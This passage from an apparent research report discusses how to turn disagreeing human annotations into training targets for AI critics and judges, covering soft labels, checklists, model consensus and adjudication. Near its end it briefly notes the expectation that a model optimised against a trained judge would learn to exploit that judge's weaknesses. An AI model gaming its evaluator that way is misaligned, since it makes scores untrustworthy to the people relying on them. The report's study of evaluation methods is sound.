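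People don't always agree on whether a statement is a hallucination. For *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a forerunner of Mu-SHROOM, five annotators judged whether each output followed from a reference. The organisers found that too few votes were close to unanimous for the distinction to be obvious, but they still used the majority vote as the official label.

The traditional view is that each item has one correct label and that disagreement is error, which more votes or adjudication should remove. This view fits many disputes about flaws. For example, the "/safedir" function does open "/safedir_backup/keys.txt", so an annotator who says it doesn't is wrong. A soft label would preserve that error, along with annotators' failures to notice flaws.

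Aroyo and Welty challenged this view in 2015, arguing that disagreement often comes from ambiguity in the item itself, as Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) recount in *What Majority Labels Hide*. Plank later named such disagreement "human label variation" and argued that it affects how researchers should collect data, train models and evaluate them. Another study found that people kept disagreeing about whether one sentence follows from another even as researchers collected more ratings, which is hard to explain by random mistakes. A 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues found that soft labels generally improve calibration, meaning that a model's confidence better matches how often it is right.

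Some of the best evidence for this side shows that people can look at the same thing and judge it differently. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied a dataset in which three people had labelled each social media post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted the words behind their choice. They looked at posts where the annotators had split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58% of the pairs who chose different labels, at least half of the words highlighted by either annotator were highlighted by both. Some pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. Different thresholds for hate speech explain this better than careless reading does.

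Bazaid and Zubiaga found a similar pattern among people who labelled Arabic YouTube comments as sexist or not. All nine annotators got at least 95% of the clear-cut test comments right. But of the three who labelled the Moroccan comments, one called 33% of them sexist and another 55%.

Both positions can be right about the same dataset, because whether a bug exists is usually a matter of fact, while whether it is worth reporting often depends on the reader's threshold. The field's experiments have moved towards the second kind of question. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) reports that the 2023 edition of a competition series on learning from disagreement dropped other material to concentrate on subjective judgements such as misogyny, hate speech and offensiveness, for which training on a single combined label makes much less sense. Results from these competitions are therefore better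 evidence about disputes over importance than about missed bugs.

### Tests from 2026

Three recent studies trained the same kind of language model on majority labels and on soft labels:

| Study | What the model had to detect | Score with majority labels | Score with soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastor and Oostdijk, macro-F1 | arguments with an unstated part | 0.647 | 0.676 |
| Bazaid and Zubiaga, macro-F1 | sexism in Arabic comments | 0.751 | 0.751 |
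| Muhumuza and colleagues, accuracy | hate speech and offensive posts | 0.691 | 0.691 |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each label. All three studies scored the models against majority labels.

Pastor and Oostdijk's gain is promising but weak evidence for soft labels. On the test set of only 149 tweets, the share of implicit arguments that the model found rose from 61% to 71%, or about five more tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, that share fell from 67% to 65%, although macro-F1 rose from 0.676 to 0.694. The soft labels came from the Dawid–Skene method rather than from raw vote shares, and the researchers changed the loss function at the same time. They call the results preliminary and say that the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement.

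Bazaid and Zubiaga ran a larger test, with 6,731 comments and two Arabic language models. They also tried a third target, in which the model predicts each annotator's label separately. Neither soft labels nor separate annotator predictions clearly changed macro-F1 in any of their 16 comparisons.

The soft labels brought the models' probabilities closer to the annotators' votes on contested comments in seven of eight cases, but moved the probabilities further from the votes on unanimous comments in six. Suppose a model gives a comment a 0.95 probability of being sexist, and soft-label training lowers this to 0.75. The new probability is closer to the votes if two of three annotators said "sexist", but further away if all three did. The models became less certain in general, without learning which comments people disagree about. Even the best model was only slightly better at picking out contested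 comments than a simple model that counts words.

This would be a problem for a critic, because a user wants it to hedge about a debatable error message but not about a path check that certainly fails.

Muhumuza and colleagues found that every model was right on about 80% of the posts on which annotators had agreed, but on less than 60% of those on which they had disagreed. Soft labels did not narrow this gap, but they reduced the model's average confidence from 0.71 to 0.65 when it was wrong about posts on the border between hate speech and offensiveness. Predicting each annotator's label separately reduced it further, to 0.50, but made the model less accurate on disputed posts.

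No training target could have closed that gap completely, because the test labels were unstable. Suppose 60% of all annotators would call a post hate speech and 40% would call it offensive. When a panel of three splits over such posts, the majority chooses "hate speech" 60% of the time. Even a model that knew the true shares could match the majority label on only 60% of these split posts. Scoring against majority labels can therefore hide an advantage of soft labels.

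All of these are classification tasks. The model chooses from a short list of labels, and every annotator has considered every item. A critic has to find the flaw and explain it, so these results can't settle which target would train the best critic.

### Soft labels for written critiques

A written critique has no vote share that the critic could copy directly. One option is to weight each training example by its support. If *c*<sub>t</sub> is the token at position *t* and *w* is the share of voters who accepted the critique, the loss is

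L = −*w* Σ log P(*c*<sub>t</sub> | the output, earlier tokens)

With *w* = 0.67, a critique has two-thirds as much weight in the critic's training as one that everyone accepted. This helps when examples conflict, but it doesn't teach the critic to be 67% confident, because the target contains only the complaint and no alternative that omits it. If no other example conflicts with it, the critic still learns to make the complaint in full.

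A closer equivalent is to train on each annotator's list separately, so that the same output appears twice with the complaint and once without it. A critic that learned this perfectly would make the complaint in two out of three samples. This is rarely desirable, because whether the critic complained about the error message would be random, and it would miss the startswith() flaw one time in three because C missed it.

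Stating the disagreement in the text of the critique, as confidence or severity, is more useful than reducing it to a single soft label. To do this, the developer needs separate votes on whether a complaint is true and on how much it matters. A complaint might get one vote in three because it is doubtful but would be serious if true, or because it is certainly true but trivial. A reader should check the first kind and can ignore the second, but the critic couldn't distinguish them from a soft label of 0.33.

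This depends on the critic predicting where people will disagree. Bazaid and Zubiaga's models mostly couldn't, so a critic might learn to add "this may not matter" to everything. Stating the reason for the disagreement, such as who can see the error message, gives the critic something to look for in the code or the task.

Soft labels fit most naturally into the reward model, which developers often train on comparisons. If the model gives two critiques the scores *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub>, its predicted probability that people prefer the first is σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>). With a share *s* of annotators preferring the first, the loss is

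L = −[*s* log σ(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − *s*) log σ(*r*<sub>2</sub> − *r*<sub>1</sub>)]

Training on a majority label keeps pushing the two critiques' scores apart. With a 2-to-1 soft label, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69. The critic then gains only a modest reward for whatever made the first critique better, which is sensible if a third of the annotators preferred the other one. Muhumuza and colleagues suggest that majority votes could make reward models overconfident in the same way as their classifiers, but they did not test this.

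For ratings from 1 to 7, the developer can use the average, but this also loses information. Ratings of 7, 7 and 1 average 5, as do three ratings of 5. The 1 may come from the only contractor who noticed that the critique describes a bug that doesn't exist, so it is worth checking the reason for a low rating before averaging.

### Merging three annotators' notes into a checklist

A developer can also combine what annotators wrote instead of counting their votes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* to train models that compare two answers, give reasons and then choose the better one. They started from a public dataset of human comparisons with explanations. In the published examples, three evaluators wrote notes on each comparison.

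GPT-5 turned the notes into checklists of specific problems. The researchers told it to merge duplicates, leave out vague remarks, ignore conflicting statements and add no opinions of its own. In the test version of the data, they kept only checklists with three to seven points. They inspected 93 cases and found that the checklists reflected the notes faithfully.

This is pooling with a veto, because one evaluator can put a problem on the checklist and another can remove it by writing the opposite. In one example, a user insisted that a "Geoffrey Hurd" had admitted to being hypnotised by Margaret Thatcher. A complaint that an answer's discussion of metaphors was irrelevant went onto the checklist even though only one evaluator made it. GPT-5 dropped another remark, that the answer named the right person, because it conflicted with another statement. It also dropped as extraneous an evaluator's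 remark that the man's first name was Douglas, although a good answer could have used this to correct the user.

The veto depends on which opinions reviewers happen to write down. In the "/safedir" reviews, B's complaint about the read-only mode would stay on the list because A and C did not mention it. If A had written that reading is all the task requires, the veto would have removed the complaint, even though A's opinion would have been the same. The critic would then receive no sign that the point was disputed.

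During training, another model matched each reason to at most one point on the checklist. The reward was

reward = average precision × (1 if the verdict is right, 0 if it is wrong)

Average precision is higher when the matched reasons come early. Suppose the checklist has four points and the model gives five reasons. If the first, third and fourth match, average precision is (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/4) / 4 = 0.60. If the third, fourth and fifth match, it is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5) / 4 = 0.36.

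A critic's reason that matches nothing on the list lowers this reward if matched reasons come after it, even if the flaw is real. This is an argument for pooling. In the example with 10 real flaws, the pooled list omits 22% of them and the majority list omits 65%, so a critic would lose reward for correct complaints far more often with the majority list.

Compared with training on the verdict alone, the checklists raised the average score on two benchmarks from 76.8% to 82.9% for a smaller model and from 80.3% to 84.6% for a larger one. Training on the verdict alone also made the reasons worse. The share that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, while with the checklists it fell to almost zero. Rewarding only the reasons also failed, because the model began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

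Wang and colleagues' experiment compares checklists with verdicts, so it doesn't show whether a pooled checklist works better than one that keeps only what most evaluators wrote. Neither this experiment nor the three classification studies compare versions of the same critic trained on majority labels, pooled lists and soft labels. A direct test would build all three targets from one set of reviews, train the same critic on each, and then give the trained critics outputs with known flaws, mixed with clean ones to count false complaints.

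### Replacing human marks with a model's consensus

In *Is Human Annotation Necessary?*, Lyu, Song and Qu (2026) compare two training targets, one made without human marks, on the same translations. To make that one, they had a language model mark the errors in each translation 256 times and selected the list most similar, on average, to all the others. They then trained the model to produce that list and repeated the process with the new model.

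Applied to the three reviews of the "/safedir" function, the same selection rule picks A's list. Based on the F1 scores calculated earlier, A's list has an average similarity to the other two of 0.58, compared with 0.25 for B's and 0.33 for C's. The rule keeps one complete list instead of voting on each complaint, but it tends to exclude unusual complaints much as voting does.

Lyu and colleagues compared this with training on human error marks for the same translations. They tested both models against human annotations from a later year, with these results for their best consensus model and for a human-trained model that learned by plain imitation:

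| Training target | Ranking translation systems | Comparing single translations | Marking errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.851 | 0.518 | 0.874 |
| Human marks | 0.826 | 0.571 | 0.915 |
| The model's consensus | 0.864 | 0.573 | 0.933 |

Models trained on the consensus were better at ranking systems and marking errors than models trained on the human marks, and about equally good at comparing single translations. The best consensus model used a more elaborate training method than imitation, but one round of plain imitation on the consensus also gave slightly better results than the human marks on all three measures.

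One possible reason is that the consensus was more consistent, since it came from a single model, while the human marks came from many people with different thresholds. But the score for marking errors favours the consensus, because the researchers used the same measure to select the training lists. They also tested only one base model. A third round of training brought little or no further improvement, which they suspect is because the model's samples had become too similar.

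The models also differed in how many errors they marked. Human annotators marked about 24,500 in the test translations, the model trained on human annotations marked 17,200, and the consensus model marked 35,600. The consensus model's ratio of major to minor errors was 0.63, close to the human ratio of 0.58, so it wasn't just adding minor errors. Some of the extra marks may be real errors that the annotators missed and others may be spurious, but nobody checked them.

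For code, a consensus has the same weakness as the Dawid–Skene method. If a model hasn't learned that abspath() doesn't resolve symbolic links, all 256 samples can omit the problem, and training on their consensus teaches the model to keep omitting it. A model fluent in both languages can usually detect translation errors, but detecting a hidden bug may require a fact the model hasn't learned.

It is safer to treat the model as one more annotator, adding its complaints to the pool and letting people vote on them. Suppose, in the example with 10 real flaws, a model finds each real flaw with probability 0.5 and marks each non-flaw with probability 0.1, independently of the annotators. After the vote, the list would have about 8.7 real flaws and 0.5 non-flaws, compared with 7.6 and 0.3 without the model.

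## Settling disagreements to produce gold critiques

A vote can settle a disagreement without anyone examining the reasons for it. The alternative is adjudication, in which the annotators discuss the disagreement, another reviewer decides it, or both happen. The result is a gold critique, which people have checked and accepted as the standard for training or scoring a critic.

### The steps of adjudication

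Procedures differ, but a complete one looks like this:

1. Two or more annotators review the output separately.
2. The developer compares their marks and selects the disagreements to resolve.
3. The annotators exchange reasons and evidence, and discuss each disagreement on its merits.
4. Anyone who changes their mind adds a new mark and a reason. The original mark stays on record.
5. A senior reviewer or a larger group takes on the disagreements that remain.
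6. The developer keeps the critique, labels it as contested or drops it.

The second step needs a written rule for which differences to discuss, because discussing all of them would take too long. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), two researchers scored 4,134 AI replies to people seeking advice. If their scores on any scale differed by two or more points, they had to share written justifications and agree on a joint score, which could differ from both originals. They tracked smaller gaps without reconciling them, since such gaps can reveal a consistent difference in thresholds.

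A rule like this can't catch a mistake that both annotators made. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), a study of Arabic posts about anxiety, two of the researchers reviewed all 1,000 labels, including 511 on which the annotators had agreed. They changed 120 of the 511, or 23.5%. Some changes may only reflect the reviewers' own reading of the guidelines, but a sample of agreed items is still worth adjudicating.

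Some datasets overwrite the annotators' first labels. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), which covers gaps in research proposals, a senior annotator's decisions replace them, so the final labels don't show where annotators disagreed. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) instead records both annotators' first labels and confidence, the senior reviewer's decision and the final label. A developer can use these records to calculate soft labels or check whether an adjudicator is unusually strict.

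The original marks are also the only ones that measure independent agreement. In *DeliChess* (2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, trainee annotators revised their labels after seeing a reference. Their mean kappa with the reference rose from 0.49 to 0.88, but the researchers warn against reading 0.88 as independent agreement.

The last step affects how many difficult cases stay in the data. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), pairs of experts agreed on 326 of 500 items about cancer patients. Adjudication settled 143 more, and the researchers dropped the other 31, nearly all because both experts had abstained. Dropping every disagreement would have removed 35% of the items and probably left an easier set.

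*SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutors, also kept ambiguous cases. A senior researcher reviewed 57 questions with inconsistent labels, removed 21 that were faulty, and kept and flagged 36 that were valid but ambiguous. A similar rule would work for critiques. The developer would drop complaints that are too garbled to judge and label a complaint as contested if competent people understand it but still disagree.

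In the "/safedir" example, the gold critique could treat the flaw that C missed as settled and B's complaint about the read-only mode as contested: "The startswith() check lets the function open files outside the directory, such as '/safedir_backup/keys.txt' (critical). If the caller needs to write to files, the read-only mode is also a flaw (contested)."

### A dataset of rated arguments

Disagreements are hardest to settle when no test or source text can show who is right. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) covers such questions in fields including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. The researchers reasoned that people who can't agree on whether utilitarianism is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is good, especially if they can see the argument the objection responds to.

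The dataset has 951 critiques of 442 "positions", which are statements or arguments. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Experts rated each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims
- Correctness: how much of what the critique asserts is true
- Clarity: how well a careful reader can pin down its meaning
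- Dead weight: how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
- Single issue: whether it keeps to one point
- Overall: how good it is, starting from strength times centrality and adjusting for the rest

Each complaint gets separate ratings for correctness and centrality, so a true but minor one can score 1 for correctness and close to 0 for centrality.

One position argues that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, through housing quotas and, if those fail, by relocating households and compensating them. The critique responds that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners shouldn't override even for the sake of equality. Four experts rated it:

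| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Correctness | Clarity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Oesterheld | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| Kastner | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Nguyen | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The annotators all gave the critique 0 for dead weight and 1 for single issue. They agree that it targets a central part of the proposal but disagree about how much it weakens the proposal.

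One person, Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five others added 512 ratings. Because many of the others' ratings went to the same few critiques, at least 614 critiques have only one rating. When two experts differ widely, they discuss the critique, and one who had overlooked something can add a new rating with an explanation, but the original stays in the dataset. Cooper also rechecked the ratings that differed most from those of the strongest AI judges.

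*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) calls the dataset LMCA and reports that by August 2026 it had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings.

### What a second look and a discussion changed

To test the ratings, Cooper and colleagues had four people rate the same 52 critiques without seeing each other's scores. A fifth person rated 43 of them and a sixth rated 23. The raters then discussed and revised their ratings in two meetings totaling seven to eight hours, and also in writing. They were told to change a rating because of the arguments, not merely because others disagreed.

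The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings as a weighted average of the differences (Δ):

*D* = 0.5 |Δ overall| + 0.2 |Δ (strength × centrality)| + 0.1 |Δ clarity| + 0.1 |Δ correctness| + 0.05 |Δ dead weight| + 0.05 |Δ single issue|

For Oesterheld's and Kastner's ratings of the housing critique, this is 0.5 × 0.57 + 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.40. If the human rater gives a clarity score below 0.5, only clarity and the overall rating count, because the other scores mean little when the critique's argument is unclear.

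Before the discussion, each rater's average distance from the average of the raters' final scores was between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, it was between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5, the best model in the study, had a distance of 0.169. The human distances are slightly too low because each rater's own final scores are part of the average.

Much of the improvement may not have required discussion. Before seeing any other person's ratings, Cooper rechecked most of her own, and her distance from the eventual average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. Her final distance was between 0.058 and 0.069, so rechecking accounts for about 70% to 85% of her total improvement. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and she had made many of the first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric. She could also see AI judges' ratings while rechecking, although these seemed to help little.

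A second look appears to remove many slips, as with the translators who reviewed their own marks. It takes much less effort than a meeting, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Why the raters disagreed

Large disagreements most often arose because raters read the text differently or disagreed about how much detail a refutation needs. Some disagreements about correctness happened because raters estimated by eye how much of a critique was true and got it wrong. These were usually easy to resolve.

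Disagreements about what a text meant were often the hardest to resolve. For example, raters critiqued a blog post by Oesterheld about anthropics, which concerns how to reason about one's own place in the world. They debated whether the post's main conclusion was that anthropics still matters to people with a pragmatist outlook, or whether this was just one of several conclusions. The answer affects how central a critique of the post's pragmatist premise is.

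Raters can disagree about how much detail to require when a critique points vaguely towards a good objection. A rater who already knows the objection can fill in the missing steps, while another may give credit only for what the critique states. Model-written critiques make this harder because they sometimes follow a correct point with text that reveals a misunderstanding of it. Code reviewers face the same problem with a vague complaint such as "the path check may not be robust".

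In the housing example, the raters disagreed about whether the position already accounted for the objection. Anyone who proposes relocating households presumably knows that this limits the households' choice. If so, the critique adds little. But the position includes no argument for why equality should outweigh choice, so another rater could reasonably consider the objection serious.

This was one of three disagreements that remained large after the meetings. In another, each side still found the other's reading of the text implausible. The third was about whether someone born without legs is as unfree as someone whose government removed their legs at birth, which depends on the rater's intuitions. In nearly all the other cases, the final ratings were within 0.3 of each other.

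Under the rubric, raters are meant to settle ambiguity by giving most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This helps only if they agree on which readings are plausible. Cooper and colleagues suggest choosing positions that supply more context, much as a code review task could specify where the program will run.

Some noise remains even in these ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports a model's score on the dataset as 100 times the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average. The dataset's creators expect even an ideal judge to score about 85.

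### Why strength and centrality count only as a product

Approval voting lets people vote for as many candidates as they like. Suppose a critique argues that approval voting is bad because it fails some criterion, but the criterion turns out to be unimportant. The critique is central but weak if its target is the claim that approval voting is good, and strong but peripheral if its target is the claim that approval voting meets the criterion.

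Both descriptions are reasonable, so raters can disagree on each score while agreeing about the critique. The dataset includes a critique of approval voting for which Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall rating of 0.35. Cooper and colleagues therefore compared only the product and didn't try to resolve differences in the separate scores.

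The same can happen with the complaint about the error message in the "/safedir" function. The complaint barely supports the important claim that the function is insecure. It certainly shows that the function prints details of the failure, but that hardly matters.

The product helps in deciding which ratings to discuss, but like a single soft label, it can be the same for a doubtful but serious complaint as for a certain but trivial one. Writing down the exact claim being criticized before rating anything helps ensure that the separate scores mean the same thing to everyone.

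### Training a judge on the ratings

Models can badly misjudge critiques that experts easily reject. One position claims to derive an "ought" from facts alone. It argues that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, that all her beliefs are true, and that Bertie therefore ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave the critique between 0 and 0.05 overall because that premise only reports what someone believes, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9.

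*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026) tested whether the expert ratings could correct such mistakes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 3.6-27B, an open-weight model, to rate a critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The model's rating was the average of the digits, weighted by the probability it gave each one. The training target was a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalised small errors less than large ones. If they had trained only on the average, the model could have matched a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

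The judge's error was how often it ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, weighted by the difference between their expert ratings. Swapping critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 counts as an error of only 0.02. Training reduced the error on unseen critiques in all five splits of the data, and closed about half the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8. In one split, longer training on only 262 critiques reduced the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

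Most of the gain came from recognising weak critiques, which are mainly model-written. These are the results for critiques in one test set that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower:

| Who wrote the critique | Number | Original model rated 0.9 or higher | Trained model rated 0.9 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model | 58 | 29% | 0% |
| A person | 42 | 10% | 0% |

The trained judge kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so it hadn't just memorised the original wording. But the dataset's creators had used AI judges to select many of the model-written critiques, partly because they were hard to rate, so the improvement might be smaller on a more ordinary sample.

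The experiment also doesn't show whether adjudication helped. Finding out would require training one judge on the first ratings and another on the revised ones, then testing both on critiques whose flaws are known. The researchers expect that a model trained to maximize the judge's scores would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

### Expert escalation

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) uses a more formal chain of decisions to evaluate how AI models report news. Two experts label each item independently, and a senior expert settles ordinary disagreements. If experts keep disagreeing about the same rule, the team rewrites it. The team treats other disputes as "reasonable pluralism", meaning that well-informed people fundamentally disagree. A larger group decides these, by majority vote if it can't agree.

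Voting at this stage is safer than voting on annotators' original lists, but it gives the most contested items a single label that looks as certain as any other. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that this hides meaningful ambiguity and plan to label such cases in future.

They also compared an AI judge built on the experts' standards with two AI systems that had to devise their own. The judge's agreement with the experts on which sources were bad had a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.03 and 0.30 for the other systems. Because those systems never saw the definitions used to score them, this shows that the judge can apply the experts' standards, but not that the standards are right.

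### Human arbitration between two models

A cheaper approach is to have models label everything and ask a person to decide only when the models disagree. *Peerify* (Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) did this with 800 claims from peer reviews of machine-learning papers. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 independently judged whether each claim was supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to determine. When they disagreed, a person saw both labels in random order, without the models' names, and could choose either or supply a third.

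They labelled all the claims twice, using different evidence each time:

| Evidence | Models disagreed | Person chose GPT-5-mini's label | Person chose Claude's label | Person chose neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' replies to the review | 320 claims | 49% | 43% | 8% |
| The paper itself | 341 claims | 49% | 40% | 10% |

The option of a third label clearly matters. In *Beyond the Keyword*, the final label matched neither annotator in 16% of disagreements.

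Objective claims needed arbitration about as often as subjective ones (41% and 38% of the time, when the evidence was the authors' replies). Daghighfarsoodeh and colleagues suggest that checking an objective claim can require finding one fact in a long paper, and that models reach different answers when they look at different passages. These disagreements look more like missed evidence than differences of opinion.

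Two people also labelled 300 claims by hand, and the pipeline's labels matched theirs 90% of the time. But the two sets of final labels, one from replies and one from papers, match on only 175 of the 800 claims, or 22%. About 20% would match by chance, given how often each label appears in each set.

An author's reply can concede a point that the paper never mentions. An adjudicator who reads the reply may therefore label a claim differently from one who reads only the paper, and both labels may be defensible. But a critic trained on one set of labels would be very different from a critic trained on the other. The evidence the adjudicator saw is part of the definition of a gold label, and the developer should record it.

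### Does the adjudicator's threshold become the standard?

*Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) objects that models trained on adjudicated labels copy the adjudicator's perspective, however neutral the guidelines are. The person who proposes a resolution may have particular influence. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), two researchers disagreed on 27 of 117 judgements. One proposed an answer to each, and the other accepted 26. The second researcher could have accepted so many because the proposals were good or out of deference to the first.

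The conceptual dataset has the same weakness, since only Cooper rated most of its critiques. Cooper gave the critique about freedom and missing legs an overall rating of 0.35, while three others gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. A judge trained only on Cooper's rating would learn to rate the critique low, although the four ratings average 0.63.

This gap seems unusually large. Three other experts each rated critiques that Cooper had also rated. Their ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by 0.139 to 0.159 on average, compared with 0.204 to 0.211 for GPT-5 on the same critiques. Cooper's ratings are therefore a fair guide to what these experts think. But the experts worked on the same project, and outsiders might have other standards.

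A developer can limit an adjudicator's influence by having different people propose resolutions and by hiding who made each original mark, as *Peerify* did. Releasing every annotator's labels alongside the gold ones, as *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* recommends, lets others apply a different threshold. These measures work less well if all the annotators miss the same kinds of flaws.

### Does discussion make people agree without making them right?

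Grant review provides some of the strongest evidence for this worry. Results presented at NIH (2017), the US medical research agency, compared reviewers who discussed applications in separate panels. Before discussion, agreement among reviewers was low (alpha = 0.08). Discussion raised alpha within panels to 0.67, but each panel settled on its own standard, and alpha between panels was −0.05.

Other research on grant review has similar findings. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites earlier studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement without making the final score more reliable. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves a proposal across the funding line in only 10% to 13% of cases.

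People don't necessarily follow whoever speaks first, though. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) varied whether a more positive or more negative reviewer opened the discussion of a conference paper. The choice of opener made no significant difference to acceptance rates. Reviewers moved towards the mean of their initial scores, which a developer could have calculated without a discussion.

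Discussion can improve accuracy when the question has a checkable answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025), discussions between AI models raised agreement and accuracy on all five datasets. People may behave differently, but they have good reason to change their minds when shown an input that makes the code fail, which is more decisive evidence than a grant panel usually has.

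Conceptual arguments are closer to grants in this respect. Cooper and colleagues' raters left three large disagreements unresolved, and people with opposite views of a critique's conclusion could agree on its strength. Both findings are encouraging, but only one group held discussions, so we can't tell whether another group would have reached the same ratings. A developer can check this by having two groups adjudicate the same sample separately and comparing their gold critiques. If the sample includes some inserted bugs and false complaints, the developer can also see whether discussion moves people towards the right answer.

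### How cost limits the dataset

Cooper and colleagues' raters took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique of a short position. If four to six people attended the meetings about the 52 test critiques, the discussions took another 30 to 55 minutes of combined working time per critique. Discussing all 951 critiques at that rate would take roughly 500 to 900 working hours. Reviews of research papers take even longer to assess. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours assessing the reviews of 82 papers.

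The rule for triggering adjudication can greatly affect how much adjudication is needed. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time on each yes-or-no judgement about a model's reasoning, but 32% of responses needed a further annotator because a single disputed step sent the whole response to adjudication. With eight steps and 95% agreement on each, this would happen to 1 − 0.95<sup>8</sup> = 34% of responses. Sending only the disputed complaint to adjudication, instead of the whole critique, avoids much of this work.

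Averaging independent ratings can cost more than adjudication. *Why do reviewers disagree?* estimates that grant funders would need 8 to 15 reviewers per application for the average score to reach a reliability of 0.75. Two annotators and an adjudicator cost less, but they are better value only if the adjudicator improves the answer.

Models can do more of the judging when they have a known flaw to check against. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to judge whether AI reviewers had found errors inserted into papers. The models agreed unanimously in 93.5% of cases, and a second check of the doubtful verdicts reversed only 2.7% of all verdicts. In *Peerify*, where the models had no known error to check against, they disagreed on at least 40% of claims.

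The judge that learned from 262 critiques made about half as many weighted ranking errors as the original model, so a few hundred careful ratings may be enough to train a model to judge critiques. It is less clear how many gold critiques a model would need to learn to write good ones, because it would also have to find the flaws itself.
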